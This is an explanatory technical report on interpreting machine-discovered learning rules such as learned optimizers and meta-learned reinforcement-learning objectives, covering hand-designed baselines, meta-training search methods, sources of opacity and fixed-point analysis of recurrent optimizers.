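# Interpreting automatically discovered learning algorithms

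## What is an automatically discovered learning algorithm?

An automatically discovered learning algorithm is a method for training machine-learning systems that was found by computer search rather than derived by a person. Its core is a learning rule, or update rule, which turns a learner's experience into changes in its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how the learner behaves. People derived almost all the rules in everyday use. The idea of searching for learning rules goes back at least to 1990, when Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed learning the settings of a simple parametric rule. Discovered rules have begun to match or beat hand-designed ones on demanding tasks only in the past decade or so.

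A discovered rule comes with no derivation. It may be a neural network with thousands of weights or a short program with some strange lines, and someone has to work out what it does and why that helps. Most attempts to explain it compare it with a rule that people already understand, so this report describes the hand-designed rules first.

### Three hand-designed rules

Suppose a learner has parameters $\theta$ and a loss $f(\theta)$, a number that measures how badly it is doing. The gradient $\nabla f(\theta)$ gives the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. Gradient descent takes a step down that slope:

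$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla f(\theta_t)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the length of the step. Training is slow if $\alpha$ is too small, but if it is too large, the step overshoots the minimum and the loss can grow.

Momentum replaces the latest gradient $g_t$ with a running average of recent ones:

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta) g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha m_t$$

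With $\beta = 0.9$, each new gradient supplies a tenth of the average. Averaging mostly cancels gradients that keep changing sign and preserves those that stay steady. People often picture this two-line rule as a heavy ball rolling downhill. According to the essay *Why Momentum Really Works*, that picture is correct but doesn't explain many important behaviours, such as the oscillations that momentum itself produces.

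Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, added a second running average, this time of the squared gradients, and divided by its square root:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha \, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\hat m_t$ is the momentum average and $\hat v_t$ is the average of squares. Both averages start at zero and are too low at first, so Adam scales them up early in training, and the hats mark this correction. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Because of the division, multiplying every gradient by 100 leaves the step almost unchanged, and the step for each parameter rarely exceeds $\alpha$, which is 0.001 by default. Adam is still one of the most common optimizers in deep learning, according to *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025), and researchers usually compare discovered optimizers against it.

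### Some terms from reinforcement learning

Many discovered rules are for reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards but no correct answers. The agent's policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The return is the sum of the agent's future rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value function $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ there. The advantage is $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. When it is positive, the action does better than the policy's average in that state, and policy-gradient methods make the action more likely.

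The agent has to estimate $V$ from experience, usually with a neural network. Waiting for the full return would be slow and noisy, so most algorithms use bootstrapping, which means training a prediction towards a target built from the learner's own later predictions. Suppose the agent predicts a value of 5, receives a reward of 1 and lands in a state where it predicts 6. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$, so the algorithm raises the earlier prediction from 5 towards 6.4. The gap of 1.4 is also a rough estimate of the advantage of the agent's action.

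The standard hand-designed algorithm for comparison is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Reusing one batch of experience for several gradient steps is economical, but it often changes the policy so much that performance collapses. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore tracked the ratio $\rho$ between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one, and maximized

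$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right]$$

where "clip" holds the ratio inside the stated range and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2 (it has nothing to do with Adam's $\epsilon$). If a good action had probability 0.5, the objective rewards raising it to 0.6 and nothing beyond. If a bad action had probability 0.5, the reward for lowering it stops at 0.4. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped objective averaged 0.82. The same objective without the clip averaged −0.39, largely because on one task it left the agent much worse than random.

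The clip removes the incentive for further change, but according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), it does not bound the ratio itself or guarantee safety.

A learning rule in this field has layers. In PPO, the computer takes the gradient of an objective, and an optimizer such as Adam turns that gradient into a parameter change. A search can replace the objective, the optimizer, or most of both.

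### The inner loop and the outer loop

Nearly every discovery method has an inner loop and an outer loop. The inner loop trains a new learner with the current rule. One complete training run, from new parameters to the end of training, is called a lifetime. The outer loop scores the lifetime, usually by the learner's final loss or return, and changes the rule so that later learners score better. It repeats these steps across many learners and usually many tasks, in a search called meta-training. Researchers then freeze the rule and use it to train new learners, often on tasks that weren't used in the search.

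In a toy example, a learner has one parameter, starts at $\theta = 1$, and takes ten steps of gradient descent on the loss $f(\theta) = \theta^2/2$. The gradient is $\theta$, so each step multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. After ten steps, $\theta$ is about 0.35 with $\alpha = 0.1$ and about 0.11 with $\alpha = 0.2$. An outer loop that tunes only the learning rate compares the two results, raises $\alpha$, and tries again. It will settle at $\alpha = 1$, where the first step reaches the minimum.

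The search has then found the best possible rate but not the reason it is best, which is that it matches the curvature of this particular loss. If a learner uses the same rate on the loss $3\theta^2/2$, each step multiplies $\theta$ by −2, so after ten steps $\theta$ is 1,024 times its starting value.

A rate can also adapt within a single run. *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (2017) describes a method that differentiates the loss with respect to the learning rate itself. *Online Architecture Search for Compressed Sensing based on Hypergradient Descent* (2026) works the derivative out by the chain rule, and the result is short:

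$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{t-1} + \gamma_\alpha \, \nabla f(\theta_{t-1})^{\mathrm T} \nabla f(\theta_{t-2})$$

When two successive gradients point the same way, their product is positive and the rate rises. When they point in opposite directions, the last step overshot and the rate falls. In the toy case, the rate switches from rising to falling exactly at $\alpha = 1$. The formula adds a new number to choose, $\gamma_\alpha$. In *Gradient Descent*, Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019) tuned that number by gradient descent too, then the number that governed that tuning, and so on. They found that with more levels of tuning, the results depended much less on the number chosen at the top level.

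All of this still tunes numbers inside a formula that a person wrote. The larger move is to let the search change the formula. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the whole step with the output of a neural network $g$ that has weights $\phi$ of its own:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g(\nabla f(\theta_t), \phi)$$

The outer loop adjusted $\phi$ to lower the learner's loss, summed over the steps of training and averaged over many training problems. Scoring only the last step would have given the search too little information. The network also has a memory, so it can express something like momentum, as well as a vast number of rules that nobody has written down. The search now covers thousands of dimensions instead of one, and working out what algorithm it found is no longer trivial.

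### How the outer loop searches

Meta-gradients are the most direct search method. The outer loop treats a lifetime as one long calculation, in which the rule's weights affect each update and, through them, the final score. It then differentiates the score with respect to those weights. This requires keeping every intermediate step in memory, so researchers cut the lifetime into pieces. Andrychowicz and colleagues differentiated through 20 steps at a time in lifetimes of 100 steps. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) similarly used a sliding window of a few updates. Cutting the lifetime biases the search because the gradient misses any effect that appears after the window ends.

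Evolution strategies do without differentiation through training. The outer loop makes $n$ copies of the rule's weights, adds random noise $\varepsilon_i$ of scale $\sigma$ to each, runs a full lifetime with every copy and records the final score $F$. It then moves the weights in the direction

$$\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(\phi + \sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

so that the noise that went with high scores counts for most. Nothing needs cutting short, but every sample costs a whole training run. Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, made this affordable with a physics simulator fast enough to train hundreds of agents a minute. Budgets vary enormously all the same. Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?*, put the cost of their own rule at around one month on a single graphics processor,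 against 4,000 processor-months on Google's AI chips for VeLO, a general-purpose learned optimizer.

Evolution can also work on programs. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) kept a population of about a thousand short programs, each of which computes an update from a gradient. Each cycle of the search draws two programs at random, copies the better one, makes a random change to the copy (inserting, deleting or altering one statement) and discards the oldest program in the population. The search started from AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and a good starting point seems to matter a great deal. The best of more than two million random programs, scored on a test task that needed little compute, was still far worse than AdamW.

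The newest approach has a language model write the candidate algorithms. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini a known algorithm, a short description of its inputs and the scores of earlier attempts, and asked it for a better algorithm. This kind of search tests tens of candidates, while blind program evolution tests thousands. However, it needs a known algorithm to start from, and for one rule in the comparison, no published algorithm was similar enough to use. The model also failed badly on a rule with many unusual inputs, though o3-mini dates from early 2025 and current models may not fail in the same way. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) combines language models with evolutionary search over executable training procedures. It keeps the network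 architecture, optimizer and training loop fixed, so that candidates differ only in the learning rule.

### Black-box rules, symbolic rules and learning inside activations

Meta-gradients and evolution strategies normally produce a black-box rule, which is stored in the weights of a neural network. This network is called the meta-network to distinguish it from the network it trains. Program evolution and language models produce a symbolic rule, which is a formula or a piece of code. Chen and colleagues preferred programs partly because people can analyse them more easily and partly because a program's length roughly indicates its complexity.

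A rule's form does not determine how easy it is to understand. In their 2025 comparison, Goldie and colleagues subjectively rated black-box rules the least interpretable and code from a language model the most. Symbolic distillation, which fits formulas to a black-box rule's inputs and outputs, ranked in between because the formulas tend to contain many constants that obscure what the formula does. Black-box rules also vary in size. In that study, the network for the rule OPEN had about 1,000 weights, and the network for LPG had about 200,000.

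Both forms differ from systems that learn only through a network's activations, the temporary values the network computes as it runs. The standard example is RL², in which meta-training produces a recurrent network, one with a memory, whose weights then stay fixed. The agent adapts to a new environment because its memory carries over from one episode to the next. Many learned optimizers also have a memory, but they take in gradients and output parameter changes for a separate network. A researcher can therefore separate a learned optimizer from that network, feed it chosen inputs and attach it to a different learner. Oh and colleagues observed in 2020 that RL² does not clearly separate the agent from the algorithm, and that what it learns is specific to one architecture.

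### The systems that researchers have tried to explain

The learned optimizer of Andrychowicz and colleagues is a small recurrent network that runs separately on every parameter, using the same weights for all of them but keeping a separate memory for each. It beat Adam and other standard optimizers on the kinds of problem it was meta-trained on. Lion, the program that Chen and colleagues found, does the same job in a few lines of code. It blends the gradient with a running average of past gradients and keeps only the sign, so every parameter moves by the same amount.

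OPEN is a learned optimizer designed for reinforcement learning. Its inputs include gradients and their averages, how far training has progressed, how deep a parameter sits in the network, and how inactive the neuron it feeds has become. It can also add random noise to the agent's parameters to promote exploration, and it adjusts the amount of noise. Goldie and colleagues meta-trained it with evolution strategies, using only the agent's final return as the objective.

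LPO (Learnt Policy Optimisation) changes PPO's objective, not its optimizer. Lu and colleagues noticed that PPO's clip can be rewritten as a penalty for moving away from the old policy, and they replaced that penalty with a neural network. The network's only inputs are the probability ratio and the advantage. They constrained the network so that a theorem guaranteeing steady improvement still applies, at least to the idealized version of the algorithm.

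LPG (Learned Policy Gradient) leaves more to the search, which has to discover what is worth predicting as well as how to use the predictions. The agent outputs a policy and a vector of 30 numbers with no preassigned meaning, and the learned rule supplies targets for both. Oh and colleagues meta-trained LPG only on toy problems such as small grid worlds. Agents that learned by it still surpassed human scores on 14 Atari games, though overall it performed worse than the better hand-designed algorithms.

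DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger successor from Google DeepMind. Its meta-network defines the loss for an agent's policy and its predictions, some of which again have no preset meaning. The meta-network was trained with meta-gradients from a large population of agents. The released version Disco103 is named after the 103 environments in its meta-training. Its developers report that DiscoRL matches or beats the best existing algorithms on several hard benchmarks.

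Human choices limited what DiscoRL could discover. People chose the meta-network's inputs and outputs and decided in advance that an agent consists of a policy and some predictions. The search could find surprising rules within that framework, but not a kind of learning that required a different one. Meta-gradients also make small improvements to the current rule rather than trying unrelated ideas, and the search takes the reward as given, although specifying a good reward is among the harder problems in the field. Language models that write code may search more widely. People also picked the training games. *GREMLIN* (2026) tests whether this is necessary by running DiscoRL's search on sixteen randomly generated environments instead. The resulting rule beat an untrained one on all 26 test games, but it is unknown whether longer meta-training would make it competitive.

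### Why an explanation is worth having

The most practical reason to interpret a learned rule is to know in advance when it will fail. The optimizer of Andrychowicz and colleagues still worked when they doubled the width of the network it was training, and when they added a second layer. It stopped working when they changed the network's activation function, the simple function that each neuron applies to its input, from a sigmoid to the more common ReLU. Nobody could have predicted that failure from the optimizer's weights. A reviewer for the conference NIPS (2016) remarked that no theoretical properties of the learned optimizers were known. Predicting failures matters more as people apply these rules to tasks less like the ones they were discovered on. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) treats as an open question how rules like Disco103 and OPEN, which were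 discovered on single-agent tasks, behave when the agent has a teammate who is learning at the same time.

An explanation can also lead to a better algorithm. Lu and colleagues studied the penalty that LPO had learned and wrote a short formula with the same main features. Anyone can use this formula without the network. In 2020, Oh and colleagues had suggested that researchers could learn from discovered rules what a good update looks like.

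Safety is another reason to interpret a learning rule, because the rule helps to shape every system it trains. Goldie and colleagues counted interpretability among their criteria partly for this reason. Oh and colleagues warned that a discovered rule may pick up unintended bias from its training environments. They thought the danger small for LPG, which receives almost no information about the domain except rewards, but called for more work on removing such bias. The bias could be hard to notice from the outside, because all the agents trained by the rule might share it, in which case comparing them would not reveal it.

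## Why is a discovered rule harder to understand than a hand-designed one?

Someone has written down the reason for every term in momentum and Adam. Momentum averages gradients so that oscillations cancel, and Adam divides by the recent size of the gradients so that their scale hardly matters. If such a rule performs badly, researchers can look for the reason that failed to hold. *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues, 2020) notes that this kind of understanding has let people find flaws in hand-designed optimizers, study when they converge and build on them. With a discovered rule, researchers have to reconstruct the reasons from the rule itself, and several things make this difficult.

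### No derivation to check

A search returns a rule and a score. A good score means that the rule works on the meta-training tasks, but very different rules can have the same score. Take the toy loss $\theta^2/2$ again, where the gradient equals $\theta$. One rule subtracts the gradient, while another ignores the gradient and subtracts the parameter's own value. On this loss, both rules make identical updates and reach the minimum in one step, so they always get the same score. If the loss is $(\theta-3)^2/2$ instead, the first rule still reaches the minimum in one step, but the second goes to 0 and stays there. The second rule is plausible because OPEN's inputs include the current value of each parameter.

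Repeating the search would at least show which features recur, but meta-training takes a lot of compute. Goldie and colleagues meta-trained each rule only once in their 2025 comparison, which they describe as standard practice. One run isn't enough to tell which features were necessary and which arose by chance.

Even a feature that recurs across runs may remain unexplained. Maheswaranathan and colleagues meta-trained optimizers on a digit-recognition network and found that, beyond a certain gradient size, a larger gradient produced a smaller update. The same behavior appeared when they repeated the meta-training from different random starting points, so it probably didn't arise by chance. They could not say what purpose it served, if any.

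Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, consider this perhaps the biggest drawback of meta-learning: it never yields an analytical solution that people can inspect and reason about. They are mostly in favour of meta-learning, as a way to model how humans learn. Their running example shows what goes missing. A biologist wants to predict the length of the next insect of a new species. Species averages are spread around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. After the biologist has seen $n$ insects with average length $\bar x$, Bayesian statistics gives the best prediction exactly:

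$$\frac{4 \times 10 + 9n\,\bar x}{4 + 9n}$$

For three insects of 16, 12 and 15 cm, the formula gives about 13.8 cm. We can also work out from it that the general average of 10 cm has a weight of 31% after one insect and 13% after three, and that the order of the insects makes no difference. Psychologists have derived new predictions from formulas like this and then tested them.

Binz and colleagues also meta-trained a recurrent network on the insect problem, and its predictions came close to the exact ones. But the 31% and the 13% do not appear in its weights. They could compare the network with the known answer here, but they write that for harder problems it is generally impossible to verify that a meta-learned algorithm is optimal. They cite a case where meta-learning missed the best solution.

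Binz and colleagues are writing about neural networks that learn through their activations, so "never" is too strong for discovered rules as a whole. A program such as Lion is an expression that people can inspect, although the search that found it did not produce a derivation.

### More memory and more inputs

Momentum keeps one number per parameter, and Adam keeps two. Momentum's running average is also linear in the gradients. With $\beta = 0.9$, a gradient of 1 contributes 0.1 to the average now, 0.09 at the next step and 0.081 at the one after, whatever other gradients arrive. The effect of a whole sequence is therefore the sum of the effects of its individual gradients.

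A recurrent learned optimizer has a more general form, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues write as

$$h_{k+1} = F(h_k, g_k), \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + w^{\mathrm T} h_{k+1}$$

Here $h$ is the optimizer's memory, $g$ is the gradient, $F$ is a neural network, and the weights $w$ turn the memory into an update. Momentum is the special case where $h$ is one number and $F$ is linear. In the version of OPEN that Goldie and colleagues studied in 2025, $h$ holds 16 numbers for every parameter and $F$ is nonlinear, so the effect of a gradient can depend on all 16 at once.

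Suppose a researcher maps a rule's behaviour by testing every combination of ten values for the gradient and ten values for each number in memory. That takes 100 combinations for momentum and $10^{17}$ for OPEN, even without counting OPEN's other inputs. An optimizer may visit only a small part of that space in practice, but the researcher would still have to find out which part.

One way to avoid the hidden memory is to write the update as a formula in the recent inputs. This is easy for momentum, where the last 20 gradients get weights of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. It is much harder for LPG. Goldie and colleagues count 19 inputs at each step, so a window of 20 steps has $19 \times 20 = 380$ variables. The original LPG took in 30 predictions for the current state, 30 for the next state and four other numbers, which makes 64 inputs a step and 1,280 over the same window.

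The number of possible formulas grows very quickly with their length. Consider formulas that use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. With $n$ operators and $v$ variables, there are

$$C_n \times 4^n \times v^{\,n+1}$$

of them, where $C_n$ is the number of ways to place the brackets (1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on). The table compares three variables, enough for a gradient and Adam's two averages, with the 380 for LPG.

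| Operators | Formulas with 3 variables | Formulas with 380 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 577,600 |
| 2 | 864 | 1.8 billion |
| 3 | 25,920 | 6.7 trillion |
| 5 | 31 million | $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ |
| 10 | $3.1 \times 10^{15}$ | $4.2 \times 10^{38}$ |

The count treats $a+b$ and $b+a$ as different formulas, but it leaves out constants, which would add endless variations. A good search doesn't have to try every formula, but a formula that used each of the 380 variables just once would still need 379 operators to join them, or 759 symbols in all. Adam's step, $\alpha \hat m/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)$, has eight symbols. When Goldie and colleagues fitted formulas to simpler rules, they capped the length at 40 or 60 symbols and did not attempt LPG or the recurrent version of OPEN.

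### Predictions that nobody defined

In Adam, $\hat m$ is an average of gradients because Kingma and Ba defined it that way. LPG has quantities with no such definition. It changes the agent's parameters in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a|s)\,\hat\pi \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y \,\|\, \hat y)$$

where the meta-network supplies $\hat\pi$ and $\hat y$. The first term makes an action more likely when $\hat\pi$ is positive, so $\hat\pi$ does the job that the advantage does in a hand-designed method. The second term moves the agent's 30 predictions $y$ towards the target $\hat y$ ($D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are). Nothing in the equation fixes what $y$ is a prediction of.

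Researchers can check an ordinary value function because it has a set target, the expected return. If it predicts a return of 5 and the agent averages 3, it is wrong by 2. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) contrasts this with LPG, where the search determines the properties of the predictions. Those predictions could include something other than value, and *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) gives the example of how often the agent visits a state.

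Discovered rules also have less theory behind them. Mathematicians have proved that temporal-difference learning, the classic bootstrapping method, converges to the expected return in small problems where the agent stores a separate value for each state. Oh and colleagues note that LPG has no such guarantee and that its predictions could in principle cycle or diverge, although they settled in grid-world tests.

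The order of the predictions is also arbitrary. Swapping two of the 30 entries, along with the matching weights in the meta-network, gives a rule that trains agents in exactly the same way. There are about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$ equivalent orderings, so there is no reason to expect a finding about the seventh entry of one LPG to hold for the seventh entry of another.

One way to make a discovered rule easier to understand is to give its predictions a meaning in advance. Oh and colleagues tried this with LPG-V, a variant of LPG that received an ordinary value function and had to discover only how to use it. Meta-training became stable, whereas the full LPG had needed several added constraints to keep it from failing. But LPG-V performed much worse than LPG on the training environments and was not clearly better than A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm. In this case, at least, the discovered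 predictions were the hardest part of the rule to interpret and were also responsible for much of its performance.

### Small changes in long runs

A person can check one Adam step by hand, but the important result of a learning rule is where the learner ends up, and that can take a very long time to emerge. The lifetimes in LPG's meta-training lasted between 1 million and 30 million environment steps. Each update used 1,280 of those steps, so a lifetime contained roughly 800 to 23,000 updates. The outcome also depends on the task, in ways that no single update would reveal. When Oh and colleagues used LPG on Atari games, it beat A2C on *Tutankham*, learned slowly on *Breakout* and settled too early on a poor policy in *Yars' Revenge*.

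Long runs can also be extremely sensitive to the rule. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, showed why with plain gradient descent, where the rule has only one adjustable number, the learning rate $\alpha$. They worked out how the final loss after $T$ steps changes with $\alpha$:

$$\frac{d f(\theta_T)}{d\alpha} = -\nabla f(\theta_T)^{\mathrm T} \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \Bigl(\prod_{j=i+1}^{T-1} (I - \alpha H_j)\Bigr) \nabla f(\theta_i)$$

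A slight change in the learning rate $\alpha$ shifts every step by an amount proportional to the gradient there. Each later step $j$ then multiplies that shift by $I - \alpha H_j$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_j$ is the matrix of the loss's curvatures at that point. With a single parameter and curvature $h$, the factor is $1 - \alpha h$. Over 100 steps, a shift of 0.001 shrinks to about 0.00000003 if the factor is 0.9 at every step, and grows to about 14 if it is 1.1.

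The factor exceeds 1 wherever the curvature is negative, as on a ridge between two valleys. Two runs that are close together when they reach the ridge can therefore move apart and settle in different valleys. Metz and colleagues demonstrated this with the loss $(w-4)(w-3)w^2$, which has one minimum at $w = 0$ and a deeper one near 3.6. They started a momentum optimizer at $w = -1.2$ and varied the momentum coefficient. With low momentum, the parameter stopped at 0. With slightly more, it crossed the ridge and reached the deeper minimum. With still more, it swung back and forth before settling in one of the two minima. After many steps, the final loss changed almost discontinuously at some values of the coefficient.

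Training with Adam, a hand-designed rule, can also be very sensitive to small changes. Metz and colleagues trained a small network with 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, a range of about 1%, and kept everything random fixed. The runs started out alike but produced drastically different networks within 40 steps. These learning rates are about 150 times Adam's default, so ordinary training may well be less sensitive. Metz and colleagues also compared the networks by their parameters, and networks with different parameters can perform equally well.

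Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, found similar behaviour in a learned optimizer. They shifted its weights slightly and measured how well it trained a small digit-recognition network. Over a few training steps, the result changed smoothly with the shift, but over more steps it became jagged in places. They chose this example from ten candidates because it showed the problem clearly, and shifting the weights in many other directions gave smooth results. Averaging the results over many small random changes to the optimizer's weights removed the jaggedness.

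This kind of chaos interferes with two natural ways to study a rule. One is to remove a part, train a learner once and see what changes. Any tiny disturbance could cause a similar change, so researchers need to average over many runs to tell whether the missing part was responsible. The other is to differentiate the final loss with respect to each of the rule's weights and see which matter most. In the 2018 experiments, the variance of these derivatives grew during meta-training until it was about twenty orders of magnitude larger than that of estimates from evolution strategies.

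### General principles and local habits

Momentum's formula separates the mechanism, a running average, from the settings $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which the user chooses for the task. A black-box rule encodes both in the same weights. For example, one of the optimizers that Maheswaranathan and colleagues meta-trained on linear regression had the best momentum settings for those particular problems built into it. The weights don't show which parts of the rule apply generally, like the averaging, and which are specific to the training problems, like these settings.

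The researchers saw the same mixture when they compared optimizers from different tasks. All of them could limit the effect of very large gradients, but the one for linear regression seldom did. The one for the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a curved valley, did it much more.

Some of a discovered rule's behavior comes from quirks of its training environments. In early experiments, Oh and colleagues found that LPG generalized better when they erased the meta-network's memory between episodes. They attribute this to the rule being less able to exploit patterns specific to one environment.

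It can be hard to tell how much of a discovered rule is specific to the tasks it was meta-trained on. In 2024, Goldie and colleagues reported that OPEN generalized strongly across environments and agent architectures. A year later, they judged that a recurrent OPEN optimizer from that work had overfitted to its meta-training games, because an algorithm very similar to Adam, written by o3-mini, did better outside those games. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since the Adam-like algorithm had a learning rate tuned for each environment and OPEN did not.

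### Why the problem may be tractable

Black-box rules are in some ways much easier to study than other neural networks, so Goldie and colleagues seem too pessimistic when they call them "almost completely uninterpretable". Many of these rules are small. OPEN has about 1,000 weights and LPG has 200,000, while a large language model has billions. A rule can also be smaller than the network it trains. The learned optimizer that Metz and colleagues built in 2018 had about 1,000 weights and trained networks with 20,000. It applied the same small network to every parameter, so there was only one function to understand.

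Researchers can also feed a rule any input they like. LPG takes in only quantities such as rewards, probabilities and predictions, not the game screen or the agent's chosen action, so a researcher could make up a sequence with a single reward in the middle and watch how the targets change before and after it, without running a game. Goldie and colleagues used artificial inputs when they trained new networks to imitate discovered rules, partly because such inputs are more varied than those from real training.

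Researchers can also repeat training. Binz and colleagues suggest studying opaque learning systems as psychologists study people, by running experiments on their behaviour. A learning rule is a better subject than a person in one respect, because researchers can restart a learner from exactly the same state, with the same random numbers, and change one thing. For small rules, they can even repeat the search that found them. Maheswaranathan and colleagues meta-trained each optimizer in only a few hours on one chip, and they released their code and the trained weights. LPG took about a day on 16 processor cores. Repeating a search on the scale of VeLO's would take far more compute.

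At least one learned optimizer has been explained completely. The linear-regression optimizer with the built-in settings was a nonlinear recurrent network, yet its memory varied almost entirely along a single direction. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues kept only that direction, the optimizer behaved almost exactly as before. It had rediscovered momentum and performed as well as momentum with the best settings. With further meta-training it began to outperform momentum, so momentum could no longer fully explain it.

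## What does a learned optimizer do with each gradient?

Maheswaranathan and colleagues explained the linear-regression optimizer by treating it as a dynamical system, a set of numbers that a fixed rule updates at each step. Researchers had already used this approach on recurrent networks trained for other tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a text.

The optimizers in the study have the form given in the last section, a state update followed by a readout:

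$$h' = F(h, g), \qquad \Delta\theta = w^{\mathrm T} h'$$

Here $h'$ is the memory after the step and $\Delta\theta$ is the parameter change. We can first study how $\Delta\theta$ depends on the gradient with the memory held fixed, and then how the memory changes.

### The update function

Putting the state update into the readout gives

$$\Delta\theta = w^{\mathrm T} F(h, g)$$

If its memory is held fixed, a learned optimizer turns each gradient value into a single parameter change. A researcher can therefore plot parameter change against gradient as a curve, even if the memory holds hundreds of numbers. Maheswaranathan and colleagues call this curve the update function. Its slope at a gradient of zero is the effective learning rate. They chose that point because all the curves they plotted were straight in the middle and bent only towards the ends.

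Familiar optimizers have recognizable curves. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 gives a straight line through the origin with a slope of −0.1. The line never changes because gradient descent has no memory of earlier gradients. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient, makes the line flat at both ends. If the cap is 1, gradients of 1 and 50 both change the parameter by −0.1.

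Momentum shifts the line that plots the update against the gradient up or down without changing its slope. After a run of positive gradients the line is lower, so the parameter keeps falling even if the next gradient is zero. RMSProp, which is roughly Adam without the momentum average, changes the slope. It divides the gradient by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. With a learning rate of 0.1, the slope is about −0.05 if that average is 4 and about −0.2 if it is 0.25. RMSProp's curve also flattens at the ends, because a very large gradient raises the average and so increases the divisor.

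Andrychowicz and colleagues drew similar curves in 2016 for an optimizer meta-trained to restyle images. For one colour channel of one pixel, they plotted the update the optimizer would make for each possible gradient, over 32 iterations of a run. The curve was often shaped like a step, as Adam's was. Sometimes it ran the opposite way from Adam's, so that a larger gradient pushed the parameter further up, the reverse of descent. They also saw signs of momentum, noisier than Adam's and perhaps with a shorter memory. But they had no method for studying the memory, so they could not say why the curve changed from one iteration to the next.

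### Fixed points

A fixed point is a memory state $h^*$ that the state update $F$ leaves approximately unchanged for a chosen gradient $g^*$, so that $F(h^*, g^*) \approx h^*$. For example, momentum with the update $v' = 0.9v + g$ has its only fixed point at $v = 0$ when the gradient is held at 0, and at $v = 10$ when the gradient is held at 1, since $0.9 \times 10 + 1 = 10$.

Nobody can solve this equation by hand for a recurrent network, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched for memory states that minimize

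$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h, g^*) - h \rVert^2$$

This quantity measures how far the memory would move in one step. Where it is close to zero, the search has found an approximate fixed point. A network may have several such points.

Close to a fixed point, a smooth function looks almost linear. With the gradient near zero, the state update becomes

$$F(h, g) \approx h^* + J\,(h - h^*) + b\,g$$

The Jacobian $J$ is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each memory number on every memory number at the next step. The vector $b$ gives the effect of the gradient. The numbers in the memory still influence one another, but an eigenvector of $J$ is a direction in which $J$ only stretches or shrinks the memory, and its eigenvalue is the factor. If we describe the memory by its position $v_j$ along each of these directions, the system splits into separate equations:

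$$v_j' = \beta_j v_j + \alpha_j g + \text{constant}$$

Apart from the constant, this is the formula for momentum, with the eigenvalue $\beta_j$ as the momentum coefficient and $\alpha_j$ as a learning rate. So near a fixed point, a recurrent optimizer with $N$ numbers in its memory behaves like $N$ copies of momentum in parallel, each with its own timescale. People had already designed an optimizer of this kind, called aggregated momentum.

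Each of these directions is called a mode. Some modes have complex eigenvalues. These modes oscillate as they decay, and the magnitude of the eigenvalue gives the timescale of the decay. A mode affects the output only if the gradient feeds into it and the readout uses it, so most of the $N$ modes may contribute almost nothing.

### An example with two modes

Suppose an optimizer has two active modes, with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, and that each adds the new gradient to what remains of the old value. With the gradient held at 1, a mode that starts at zero has the value

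$$\frac{1 - \beta^k}{1 - \beta}$$

after $k$ steps. The table shows how far each mode amplifies the gradient.

| Steps | Mode with $\beta = 0.9$ | Mode with $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 8.78 | 2.00 |
| Limit | 10.00 | 2.00 |

If both modes have a learning rate of 0.01, the optimizer's first step has length 0.02 and its steps eventually grow to 0.12, although the gradient never changes. (The formula for momentum at the start of this report multiplies each gradient by $1-\beta$, which removes the amplification. Here that factor is part of the learning rate.)

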